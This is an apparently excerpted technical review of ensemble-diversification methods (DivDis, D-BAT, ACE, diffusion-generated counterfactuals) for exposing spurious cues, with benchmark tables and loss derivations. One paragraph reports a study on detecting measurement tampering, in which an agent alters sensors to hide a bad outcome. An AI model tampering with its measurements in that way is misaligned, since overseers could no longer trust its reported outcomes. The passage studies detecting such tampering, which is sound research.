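Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the digit-and-vehicle pictures of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, on which ordinary networks use only the digit. They trained on pictures in which digit and vehicle were perfectly paired, and used randomly paired ones as unlabeled data. DivDis reached over 75% accuracy on the vehicle, while ordinary training and two methods designed for weaker correlations did no better than guessing (50%). The researchers also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that affect a prediction. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, even for a training picture that both labeled the same way. This is better evidence of two distinct hypotheses than any accuracy score. The advantage of DivDis shrank as they added mismatched pictures to the training data.

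The method also worked on text. In MultiNLI, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Lee and colleagues made words such as "never" and "nobody" a perfect sign of contradiction in the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 71.5% for DivDis and 22.8% for ordinary training.

Results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, were more mixed. The researchers built four tasks in which one attribute always accompanied another in training:

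| Attribute to predict | Proxy | Ordinary training, worst group | DivDis, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | Wearing lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |

Ordinary training did slightly better than DivDis on the wavy hair task. Its relatively high score suggests that the model already relied heavily on hair, which left DivDis less to correct.

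DivDis's weakest result is on the usual version of CelebA, where the label is hair color, the proxy is gender and the correlation between them is incomplete. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice, a method that trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Just Train Twice can use the few training examples that break the correlation, but DivDis has no special way to do so. However, Just Train Twice needed labels for the small groups to tune its settings. With settings tuned on average accuracy instead, it scored 40.6%, according to its developers, while DivDis still scored 55.0%.

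Two medical tests are closer to real use. In Camelyon17, a classifier must label small images of lymph node tissue as tumor or normal. With about 456,000 labeled images from some hospitals and 600,000 unlabeled ones from another, DivDis scored 90.4% on hospitals missing from the labeled data. The best of the five other methods that used unlabeled data scored 86.7%. But nobody had identified in advance two rules that the heads should find. The score shows that one head transferred well to new hospitals, but it is little evidence of whether the other represents a meaningful alternative.

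The second test has a known proxy. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in the chest, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. Lee and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For patients without a drain, AUC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis, while for those with a drain it barely changed (0.904 to 0.902). The selected head seems to rely somewhat more on the lung, but the improvement is much smaller than on the artificial datasets.

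Daniels and colleagues later tested DivDis with language models on a problem called measurement tampering, in which a model learns to predict whether an outcome is good from several measurements of it. In trusted data the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" are completely correlated. In untrusted data, an agent may have altered the measurements to hide a bad outcome. On both datasets they tested, DivDis separated real good outcomes from faked ones better than two simple baselines did, but worse than ACE. The best method overall was a classifier trained on cases where the measurements contradict each other; neither DivDis nor ACE used such cases.

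### Four cues at once

All these image and text tests used two heads for one label and one proxy. To see whether DivDis could find more than two cues, Lee and colleagues used collages from Teney and colleagues. Each collage combines small pictures of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object. In training, any one of the four pictures is enough to predict the label. Lee and colleagues then tested on collages in which the four no longer matched, and recorded the best accuracy that any head or model achieved for each cue, where guessing gives 50%.

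| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Teney and colleagues, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Teney and colleagues, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |

Four heads did about as well as 8 or 16 separate models, with far fewer parameters (3,496, against 54,304 for the 16 models). But the four heads did not represent four different hypotheses. No head got much above chance on the object photographs, the hardest cue, although a model could reach 68.7% on them. A user who looked at the heads would therefore have seen little sign that the photographs predicted the label.

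Whether DivDis does better than the older method of Teney and colleagues also depends on the setup. When Lee and colleagues tested both on images twice as wide and twice as high, the older method found only the digit, while four DivDis heads did about as well as before. This is probably because a penalty on responses to the input becomes harder to use as the number of pixels grows. On the original small collages, however, the older method did better than DivDis when it had up to 96 models.

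In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a different problem. They adjusted several copies of a trained classifier to corrupted images without labels, then combined the copies' predictions. Making the copies respond differently to the input helped more than pushing their predictions apart. But their goal was to improve the combined accuracy, so this doesn't tell us which approach gives the clearer set of alternatives.

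### Costs and conditions

A DivDis training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, because the network processes an unlabeled batch as well as a labeled one. Extra heads add little to this because they share everything except the last layer, whereas training separate models takes more time and memory with each model added.

The harder requirement is that the unlabeled data include inputs on which the two rules differ, since DivDis can't separate the rules without them. If every unlabeled picture shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, any two heads that label these pictures correctly and confidently have a mutual information of 0.69, whichever rules they use. Training can then lower the objective only by making a head wrong or unsure. How often the rules differ also matters. Daniels and colleagues prove that the true pair of rules is sure to minimize the mutual information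 only when the rules' answers are independent on the unlabeled data. If both classes are equally common under both rules, independence requires a mix rate (the share of unlabeled inputs on which the rules differ) of exactly one half.

The user also has to choose λ₁ and λ₂. Lee and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 for Waterbirds with complete correlation and to 1,000 for the MultiNLI task. On standard Waterbirds, they found that settings with high accuracy on held-out training data also had high worst-group accuracy, and concluded that users could tune the method without labels from the new setting. This is doubtful under complete correlation, because a network that has learned only the proxy also gets a perfect score on held-out training data. Daniels and colleagues found that, across five completely correlated datasets, the loss on held-out training data was roughly uncorrelated with DivDis's performance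 in the new setting.

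## Training each new model to disagree with the last (D-BAT)

D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) first trains a model in the standard way, then trains another to disagree with it. DivDis trains all its heads together, so none of them comes from a standard run. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) trains the D-BAT models separately, with no shared weights. A later model can therefore learn features that an earlier one ignored, whereas DivDis heads must all use the same set of features.

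### The worst case for model 1

Suppose model 1 has learned from the labeled pictures, and we want to know how often it will be wrong on new ones. We can't measure this error rate without labels for the new pictures, but we can put an upper limit on it.

Let H be the set of models that fit the training data best, which is the near-optimal set with a tolerance of zero. Let d(f, g) be the share of unlabeled inputs on which models f and g give different answers. The argument has three steps:

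1. Assume that some model h* is optimal both on the training data and on the new data.
2. If h* gives the right answers on the new data, then model 1 is wrong exactly where it differs from h*. Its error is d(f₁, h*).
3. Since h* belongs to H, this error is at most the largest disagreement between model 1 and any member of H.

In symbols,

error(f₁) = d(f₁, h*) ≤ max d(f₁, g) over all g in H.

We can compute the right-hand side without new labels by finding the model that fits the training data and disagrees with model 1 as much as possible. This model is also a useful alternative hypothesis.

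In the cow example, suppose model 1 uses the background, and the unlabeled pictures are half cows on sand and half camels on grass. The animal rule contradicts model 1 on every picture, while the rules "cow and grass" and "cow or grass" each contradict it on half. The search therefore picks the animal rule, and the limit of 100% is also model 1's true error. If model 1 had used the animal instead, the search would have picked the background rule and returned the same limit, although model 1's true error would be zero. So we can't tell from the search which of the two rules is right.

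The assumption in step 1 fails if the labels change meaning between the two settings. For example, if a new hospital uses a stricter definition of a tumor, a model that perfectly reproduces the old hospitals' labels must get some of the new hospital's labels wrong. The correct rule for the new hospital is then outside H, and model 1's error can exceed the limit.

### The procedure and the agreement penalty

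Searching only among models that fit perfectly is impractical, so D-BAT puts both goals into one loss:

1. Train model 1 on the labeled data in the ordinary way, then leave it unchanged.
2. Start model 2 from new random weights.
3. At each step, compute model 2's classification loss on labeled examples and its agreement with model 1 on unlabeled ones.
4. Adjust model 2 to reduce the classification loss plus α times the agreement, where α sets the strength of the penalty.

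For two classes, the agreement on an unlabeled input is

A = −ln[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁(0) is the probability that model 1 gives to class 0, and so on. If each model picked a label at random according to its own probabilities, the expression in brackets would be the chance that they picked different labels.

Take one unlabeled picture, a cow on sand, which model 1 labels "camel" with 99% confidence. Model 2's penalty depends on its answer:

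| Model 2's answer | Chance of different labels | Agreement penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 99% camel | 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198 | 3.92 |
| 50% camel, 50% cow | 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 99% cow | 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802 | 0.02 |

Model 2 receives a much larger penalty for an uncertain prediction than for confidently contradicting model 1, whereas a DivDis head can make uncertain predictions and still reach zero mutual information. If model 1's prediction for a picture is split 50–50, the penalty is 0.69 whatever model 2 predicts, so the picture has no influence on model 2.

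D-BAT computes the penalty one picture at a time, so small batches are enough, whereas estimating mutual information takes many pictures. Pagliardini and colleagues also argue that disagreement measures diversity better than mutual information does, but which one works better in practice depends on the mix rate.

Gradient descent can't directly maximize the number of inputs on which the two models disagree, so D-BAT uses a smooth penalty instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that this penalty has no formal guarantee of optimizing the actual count, even with unlimited data. They prove such a guarantee for a different penalty, −ln(1 − p₂(ŷ)), where ŷ is model 1's answer. D-BAT's formula reduces to this one when model 1 is completely certain, so the missing guarantee may matter little when model 1 is confident.

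With more than two classes, D-BAT keeps the class that model 1 predicts and merges the others into one, so that the two-class formula applies. If model 1 gives cow 90%, camel 7% and horse 3%, these become 90% cow and 10% not cow. Model 2 can then lower the penalty by moving its probability from cow to camel or horse. Using model 2's predicted class instead worked equally well in the experiments.

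To train a third model, D-BAT averages the penalties for agreeing with models 1 and 2, and it continues in the same way for later models. With only two classes, this causes a problem wherever models 1 and 2 disagree, because model 3 must agree with one of them. If all three models are 99% confident, the average penalty is (3.92 + 0.02)/2 = 1.97. If model 3 gives a 50–50 answer instead, the penalty is only 0.69, so training pushes it toward 50–50 answers on those pictures.

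### Why the models take turns

The worst-case argument treats the two models symmetrically, and Pagliardini and colleagues first derived a loss for training both at once. They found joint training unstable. One likely reason is that each model has to learn to disagree with another that is still changing.

The researchers had some success training the models jointly on a toy problem, but this tended to produce more complicated rules. A single vertical line could separate the two classes of points, while other solutions needed several lines. Training in sequence found the vertical line first and then a more complex boundary. Joint training found two boundaries, both more complex than the line, so it missed the solution that ordinary training finds. The researchers considered this a drawback because the simplest rule might be the right one.

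As Benoit and colleagues also describe it, the first D-BAT model is the result of ordinary training. The set therefore always includes one hypothesis that a standard run reached, at least with that seed and architecture. D-BAT then trains model 2 to contradict model 1. If model 1 had learned the animal, D-BAT would push model 2 towards the background even if no standard run ever learned the background rule. If another seed led model 1 to a different rule, model 2 would have that rule to contradict instead.

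### When disagreement finds the other feature

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a very simple setting, D-BAT finds the feature that the first model ignores. Each input has two features, *c* and *s*, which can be 0 or 1. In the training data both always equal the label, and the two labels are equally common. Model 1 outputs *c* and ignores *s*. The unlabeled inputs are those where *c* and *s* differ. Under these conditions, the D-BAT solution for model 2 is to output *s* and ignore *c*.

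The proof only has to check four possible inputs. To fit the training data, model 2 must output 0 when both features are 0, and 1 when both are 1. When *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, model 1 outputs 1, so the penalty is lowest if model 2 outputs 0. When *c* = 0 and *s* = 1, model 1 outputs 0, so the penalty is lowest if model 2 outputs 1. Model 2's output therefore equals *s* in all four cases.

D-BAT needs unlabeled inputs with conflicting features, which may be hard to collect if cows stand only on grass. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) propose generating these inputs with diffusion models, a type of image generator. They found that diffusion models can produce pictures with new combinations of features even after training on pictures where the features always go together. Models can then be trained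 to disagree on the generated pictures, as in D-BAT.

The proof also depends on the input containing nothing but the animal and the background. With only four possible inputs, "use the animal" is the same function as "use the background, but invert the answer on unlabeled pictures", but with real photographs the two can differ. If the unlabeled pictures are darker, model 2 could use the background in bright pictures and invert the answer in dark ones. It would then fit the training data and contradict model 1 on the unlabeled pictures without having learned anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when it is easier to tell the unlabeled data from the training data than to learn another feature.

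The best value of α ranged from 1 to 0.000001 in the experiments, partly for this reason. Large networks needed a smaller α because they find such tricks more easily. A small α also worked better when the unlabeled data resembled the training data, since a strong penalty would then force model 2 to contradict answers that were probably right.

### Tests on images

The researchers trained two models for each of six image tasks and reported the accuracy of whichever did better on labeled validation data. In three artificial tasks, the proxy and the intended feature were completely correlated in training:

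- **Colored MNIST.** Each handwritten digit had its own color. The test pictures had random colors, so only the shape was useful.
- **MNIST with Fashion-MNIST.** A 0 or 1 sat above a picture of a coat or dress, and the test labels followed the clothing.
- **MNIST with CIFAR-10.** These were digit-and-vehicle pictures like those of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, and the test labels followed the vehicle.

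The other three tasks were Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and Office-Home. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles of picture. The models trained on its product photographs and clip art and were tested on its ordinary photographs.

The unlabeled data came from the same kind of source as the test data in one setup and from a different source in the other. In the second setup, for example, the lower half of the stacked pictures showed other kinds of clothing, or frogs and cats instead of vehicles.

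| Task | Standard run | D-BAT, similar unlabeled data | Standard run, second setup | D-BAT, different unlabeled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| MNIST with Fashion-MNIST | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| MNIST with CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
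| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

(The second setup for colored MNIST used only five digits, so guessing gives 20% there instead of 10%.)

The artificial tasks are the clearest evidence that D-BAT finds a second hypothesis. The standard runs scored close to guessing, which means they had learned the color or the digit and almost nothing else. Since model 1 is a standard run, the high scores must come from model 2. The clothing result also held after the change to other kinds of clothing, but the vehicle result mostly did not, with a score of 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

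Waterbirds is a weaker test here than in the DivDis experiments, because the background matched the bird in only 95% of the training pictures and the measure was average accuracy. A classifier using only the background would score about 50% on this test set. The standard run scored 86%, so it already relied heavily on the bird. Benoit and colleagues later ran D-BAT on Waterbirds with background and bird completely correlated, and found that results depended heavily on the choice of architecture and pretraining. The second-best choice reached a worst-group accuracy of 57.1%. The best choice beat the next one by 10 to 20 percentage points across Waterbirds and Office-Home, for both D-BAT and DivDis, but no choice was best on both datasets.

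On Office-Home, the gain for a single model was within the noise. Averaging the two D-BAT models gave 52.7%, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary pair.

The Camelyon17 gain is large, even when the unlabeled images come from a different hospital than the test images. But nobody identified what the two models had learned, and the best α was 0.000001. At that setting, two 99% confident models that agree on an image add only about 0.000004 to the loss, while a correct, 99% confident answer on a labeled image adds 0.01. So it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from model 2 learning a different rule.

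The researchers also relied on labels that a user might not have. On the three natural datasets, they used labeled validation data to tune α and to pick the better model. In the artificial tasks, the proxy was random in the validation data, so validation accuracy showed which model had avoided it.

### Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

If one model assigns 99% probability to "cow" and another assigns 99% to "camel", averaging their predictions gives 50% for each. A D-BAT ensemble's prediction for an unfamiliar picture can therefore be uncertain even when every member's prediction is confident.

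Pagliardini and colleagues first tested this on pairs of models that separated handwritten 0s from 1s, with the digits 2 to 9 as unlabeled data. They made artificial inputs by blending a 0 and a 1 in proportions that included values below 0% and above 100%, which give pictures unlike either digit. Ordinary ensembles made uncertain predictions only near the halfway blend, and their members hardly differed on the extreme pictures. The D-BAT pairs also made uncertain predictions on the extreme pictures. All the ensembles had about 99% test accuracy.

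The uncertainty of the D-BAT pairs varied a lot between runs. The researchers attribute this to the many ways two models can disagree. Someone using D-BAT to list hypotheses may therefore get a different model 2 from a second run.

The second test used ensembles of four models trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, with the other five as unlabeled data. The ensembles then classified pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 other categories. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen label a probability above 0.9, as did a method based on dropout. Most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. On the five labeled categories, D-BAT ensembles were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles.

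These results are good evidence that D-BAT makes ensembles less overconfident, but weaker evidence that it finds meaningful alternatives. A model can disagree with another about a picture of a frog without having learned a sensible rule for classifying cars and trucks.

D-BAT's penalty did much less on ImageNet. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) applied it to five models that shared a fixed, pretrained body. Only the models' last layers were trained, all together. The unlabeled data were artistic versions of ImageNet objects. On slightly corrupted photographs, the five models gave an average of 1.04 distinct answers per picture, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for classifiers, their combined accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 37.9% for a single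 model and 39.9% for an ensemble trained with varied settings.

The models' averaged confidence was slightly better than an ordinary ensemble's at detecting wildlife photographs from outside ImageNet (AUC 0.966 against 0.958), but worse at detecting slightly corrupted ones (0.594 against 0.619). The shared body may partly explain this, because it prevents the models from learning separate features, as the original D-BAT models could. Rubinstein and colleagues chose it to save computation, because the penalty compares every pair of models and the computation it requires grows with the square of their number.

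## How unlabeled data determines which hypotheses are found

DivDis and D-BAT both need unlabeled inputs on which the rules disagree, but the proportion of such inputs that works best for one method works poorly for the other. With the same labeled pictures and network, changing the unlabeled pictures can turn D-BAT's second model from an animal classifier into one that misclassifies the training pictures.

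### The mix rate

If the animal rule and the background rule disagree on 10 of 100 unlabeled pictures, their mix rate, *r*, is 0.1. On completely correlated training data, it is 0. For more than two rules, Daniels and colleagues count the inputs on which at least two disagree.

Benoit and colleagues instead report a "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which the proxy rule agrees with the true one. The mix rate is one minus this ratio, so it is 1 for their "inversely correlated" data and 0.5 for their "balanced" data.

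A mix rate depends on the pair of rules being compared as well as on the set of pictures. The same photographs might have a mix rate of 0.5 for animal against background and 0.02 for animal against "is there a fence?". Measuring the mix rate directly requires knowing both rules, but the method is supposed to discover them.

### One pair of rules, two losses

Suppose that both classes are equally common under both rules, and that the mismatched pictures are half cows on sand and half camels on grass. If the heads are certain of their answers, the mutual information between the animal rule and the background rule is

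ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

For D-BAT, with models that are 99% confident, the average penalty is 3.92(1 − r) + 0.02r.

| Mix rate | Mutual information (DivDis) | Average agreement penalty (D-BAT) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 3.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 2.95 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

At a mix rate of 0.1, the animal and background heads agree too often to be independent, as DivDis trains them to be. They would have to disagree on another 40% of the unlabeled pictures, all of them cows on grass or camels on sand. Disagreeing on those pictures conflicts with the training labels, unless the network can distinguish labeled pictures from unlabeled ones.

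At a mix rate of 1, the animal and background rules disagree too often. Suppose a head classifies by the animal when it faces left and by the background when it faces right. If both directions are equally common, this head disagrees with a background head on half the unlabeled pictures and has zero mutual information with it. It also labels every training picture correctly, so DivDis's objective scores this blend as better than the animal rule.

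D-BAT's penalty always falls as disagreement rises, so the animal rule is ideal at a mix rate of 1. At lower mix rates, model 2 could reduce the penalty further by also disagreeing with model 1 on cows on grass and camels on sand, but then it would misclassify pictures like the training ones. Marchant and colleagues write the quantity that D-BAT ideally maximizes as the disagreement rate on unlabeled data times the penalty's weight α, minus the error rate on labeled data. If the matched unlabeled pictures look just like the training pictures, disagreeing with model 1 on all of them raises the disagreement term by α(1 − r) and the error rate by 1, so it increases the total only if α(1 − r) is above 1.

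D-BAT's actual loss uses logarithms and has the same threshold. When model 1 is certain, the loss on matched pictures is lowest if model 2 gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + α(1 − r)). With α = 5 and a mix rate of 0.5, that probability is 29%, so model 2 would mislabel cows on grass. Lowering α to 0.1 at the same mix rate raises it to 95%.

By this calculation, a small α should let D-BAT find the animal rule at any mix rate above zero. But the calculation assumes that model 2's answers to matched and mismatched pictures are independent, which isn't true in a real network. With a very weak penalty, training may produce the background rule again.

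### Lines in a square

Benoit and colleagues work out the consequences exactly for a simple case. They use the square from the first DivDis experiment, with label 0 at the upper left and label 1 at the lower right. The true rule is a vertical line, with label 1 on the right. They assume that model 1 has learned the horizontal line, with label 1 below it. The two rules disagree in the upper-right and lower-left quarters. Model 2 must also be a straight line through the center, and it depends on the unlabeled points as follows:

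| Unlabeled points | Model 2 with D-BAT's loss | Model 2 with DivDis's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two conflicting quarters (mix rate 1) | Vertical line, the true rule | Diagonal line |
| All four quarters equally (mix rate 0.5) | Horizontal line with its labels swapped | Vertical line, the true rule |

This is the paper's Proposition 1. For D-BAT at a mix rate of 1, the vertical line and the inverted horizontal line both contradict model 1 on every unlabeled point, but only the vertical line fits the training data. At a mix rate of 0.5, only the inverted horizontal line contradicts model 1 on every unlabeled point, and it misclassifies every training point.

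The proof assumes that both models are always certain. A single point of agreement then adds −ln 0, which is infinite, to the loss, and no choice of α can offset it. This makes the result more severe than the calculation above. When the researchers trained ordinary linear classifiers on 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points, D-BAT's second line rotated gradually from the true rule towards the inverted one as the mix rate fell from 1 to 0.5.

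With DivDis's loss, the second line has to disagree with the first on exactly half the unlabeled points. For a mix rate r from 0.5 to 1, this puts the second line at an angle of 90° − arctan(2 − 1/r) from the horizontal, which is 90° at r = 0.5, 56° at r = 0.75 and 45° at r = 1. The second line always fits the training data, but it matches the true rule only at r = 0.5.

The proposition covers only a sequential variant of DivDis, which fixes the first classifier before training the second. Benoit and colleagues give no proof for the usual version, where the heads train together and influence each other. In their experiments, the usual version found both rules at a mix rate of 0.5 and missed the true one at a mix rate of 1. Replacing the lines with small neural networks did not change which mix rate suited D-BAT and which suited the sequential DivDis.

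### From lines to photographs

Benoit and colleagues repeated the comparison on the digit-and-vehicle pictures. They varied how often the unlabeled pictures paired digits and vehicles differently from the training pictures. They then tested how well the better of the trained models predicted the vehicle label in pictures where digit and vehicle were unrelated.

D-BAT was most accurate at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. The methods lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other mix rates. Both fell to chance accuracy as the mix rate approached 0. The pattern was the same for pictures that paired digits with clothing.

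These tests used large weights on the disagreement terms (5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis), which might have exaggerated the problem. With α = 5, the calculation above predicts problems for D-BAT at any mix rate below 0.8. But choosing the best weight for each mix rate did not remove the pattern, and larger weights generally gave better test accuracy. Training more models did not fix the problem either.

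The effect was much smaller on CelebA, with hair color as the label and gender as a completely correlated proxy. The table gives average test accuracy, again with the sequential version of DivDis:

| Method | Mix rate 0 | Mix rate 0.5 | Mix rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 74.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| DivDis, sequential | 73.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |

Each method still does best at the mix rate the proposition predicts, but it scores only one or two points lower at the other method's best rate. With no conflicting pictures, it scores 10 to 13 points lower. On realistic photographs, having plenty of conflicting inputs may matter more than having a particular share of them, although this test included no mix rates between 0 and 0.5, where natural data may often lie.

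Uneven classes may also blur the difference. Two rules give independent answers when the mix rate equals

p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0),

where p₁(0) is the share of inputs that rule 1 puts in class 0, and so on. This is 0.5 for balanced classes. In the version of CelebA that Daniels and colleagues built, however, nearly all the conflicting pictures are of one kind. When they set the mix rate there to 0.75, the formula also gave 0.75, so the hair rule and the gender rule were independent even though they disagreed on three quarters of the pictures. DivDis's best mix rate is therefore not always one half, and a user would need to know the class shares under both rules to work it out.

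Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabeled data with a suitable mix rate, or estimating the mix rate and combining the two losses accordingly. They also found that the best unlabeled data depends on the architecture, since the architecture influences which rule model 1 learns.

### Disagreeing on only some inputs (ACE)

ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, is the method of Daniels and colleagues. It needs only a lower bound on the mix rate, which the user supplies. (Two of the paper's six authors work at the company Aligned AI, which partly funded the research, and a footnote describes the method as "patent pending".)

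ACE pushes the heads apart on the unlabeled inputs where they already disagree most and leaves the others alone. With two heads, two classes and a lower bound r̄, a training step goes as follows:

1. Compute both heads' usual classification loss on a labeled batch.
2. For each unlabeled input, multiply head 1's probability for class 0 by head 2's probability for class 1. Then do the same with the classes swapped.
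3. Select the *k* inputs with the highest first product (call this set T₀₁) and the *k* inputs with the highest second product (T₁₀). Here *k* is half of r̄ times the number of unlabeled inputs in the batch.
4. Treat these disagreements as if they were correct labels, and adjust the heads to be more confident in them.

The loss on the unlabeled batch, apart from adjustable weights, is

(1/k) Σ over T₀₁ of [−ln p₁(0) − ln p₂(1)] + (1/k) Σ over T₁₀ of [−ln p₁(1) − ln p₂(0)].

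In a batch of 64 unlabeled pictures with r̄ = 0.5, *k* is 16. Suppose head 1 gives a picture a 60% chance of being a cow and head 2 gives it 45%. The probability that head 1 answers "cow" and head 2 answers "camel" is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. If this is among the 16 highest values, the picture adds 1.11 to the sum for its set, and training reduces this by raising head 1's probability for "cow" and head 2's for "camel". If both heads give a picture a 95% chance of being a cow, the product is only about 0.05. The picture will probably not be selected, so training won't push the heads to disagree about it.

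Unlike DivDis, ACE penalizes uncertain answers on the selected inputs. It also trains its heads together, unlike D-BAT, which works because each head learns from fixed labels instead of from the other head's changing probabilities. However, ACE can only amplify differences that the heads already have. Early in training, these differences may not be meaningful, so ACE raises its bound from 0 to r̄ over several passes through the data. This gradual increase substantially improved results for r̄ = 0.5 at low mix rates.

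Taking equal numbers from T₀₁ and T₁₀ makes sense only if both kinds of disagreement are about equally common. For the less balanced datasets, Daniels and colleagues instead selected the most likely disagreements of either kind. The choice between these methods significantly affected performance.

### What the lower bound guarantees

The argument for ACE is based on which losses are proper, meaning here that the true rules reach the loss's lowest possible value. DivDis's loss is proper only when the rules are independent, and D-BAT's only when the mix rate is 1. ACE's loss is proper whenever the assumed share of each kind of conflict is no larger than the real share.

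Suppose that five of 100 unlabeled pictures show cows on sand and five show camels on grass. With r̄ = 0.1, ACE selects five disagreements of each kind. A perfect animal head and a perfect background head disagree on exactly those ten pictures, so their loss is zero. With r̄ = 0.5, ACE selects 25 of each kind. At least 40 of those 50 selections must be pictures on which the two perfect heads agree, so the loss pushes the heads away from the right answer.

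A bound that is too low is safe in this sense, but it allows more hypotheses. If the true mix rate is 1 and r̄ is 0.1, two heads that disagree on only a tenth of the pictures can also reach zero loss. Properness guarantees only that the loss does not penalize the true pair. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training loss is also proper, even though it does nothing to separate the rules.

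### Results at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 on six completely correlated datasets: points in a square, digits with clothing, digits with vehicles, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They set the mix rate on each dataset to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three seeds per configuration. They measured accuracy on both rules, so recovering the background in Waterbirds counted as well as recovering the bird, and compared the results with a standard run. They used test labels to match heads to rules.

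ACE with a bound of 0.1 did better than every other method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its performance fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, ACE was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above, and did poorly below that. DivDis had its own best results at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and each got worse as the mix rate moved away from that value, which is consistent with what Benoit and colleagues found.

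The lower-bound loss fails at high mix rates, even though the bound holds there and the loss is proper. It probably fails because it doesn't determine the heads' answers on most of the conflicting pictures.

D-BAT had a low median accuracy at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to datasets where neither rule is much simpler than the other, so that model 1 learns a mixture and model 2 has no clean rule to contradict. They saw signs of this on standard Waterbirds, with its incomplete correlation. D-BAT identified the bird correctly only 60.2% of the time, but this rose to 89.6% when the researchers trained model 1 on background labels. (D-BAT also trained each model for half the allotted passes through the data, with half the batch size, which may have held it back.)

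DivDis had a different bias. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it recovered the intended rule more accurately than the proxy, although both rules fit the training data and standard training tends to learn the proxy. This bias is useful for building a good classifier but less so for seeing both hypotheses clearly.

In the measurement tampering test, ACE with a bound of 0.1 came within one percentage point of the best method's AUC on one dataset and clearly beat the simple baselines on the other.

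### Tuning without new labels

To choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training, Daniels and colleagues add the classification loss on held-out labeled data to the disagreement loss on held-out unlabeled data. They give the disagreement loss a weight of 1, whatever its weight in training, and keep r̄ fixed. This procedure needs no labels from the new setting.

This total predicted test accuracy almost perfectly for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT it predicted well only when the mix rate suited the method. Held-out classification loss alone would have been misleading for ACE, because models with a lower loss tended to do worse in the new setting.

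The user still has to choose r̄. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with a range of values and taking the highest one that does not make the total loss much worse. If r̄ exceeds the true mix rate, ACE has to force disagreements where there are none, so the loss should rise. In their tests on four image datasets, this signal was very strong on the artificial ones and moderately strong on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, they chose the cutoff for "much worse" using the true mix rates and test results, so the same cutoff may not work on new data. The search also requires many training runs.

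### Substitutes for natural unlabeled data

When nobody has pictures of cows on sand, a diffusion model may be able to generate them, as in DiffDiv, a method by Scimeca and colleagues. In their experiments, the models in each ensemble had 3,000 generated pictures to disagree on.

The diffusion model's pictures are most useful after an intermediate amount of training. After too little, they contain many new combinations but do not resemble the data. After too much, the model reproduces the training combinations almost perfectly and rarely produces new ones. For their three datasets, Scimeca and colleagues used models trained for 100, 800 and 1,200 passes through the data.

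In one set of face photographs, ethnicity, gender and age each predicted the training label perfectly. Without a diversity term, all 100 networks relied mainly on ethnicity. When the networks were trained to disagree on generated pictures, up to 23% relied mainly on another cue, compared with up to 38% when they were trained to disagree on real photographs whose features were uncorrelated. Both of these results came from a loss that pushes each network's output away from the ensemble's average. With a loss adapted from DivDis, the shares were 2% and 6%, respectively.

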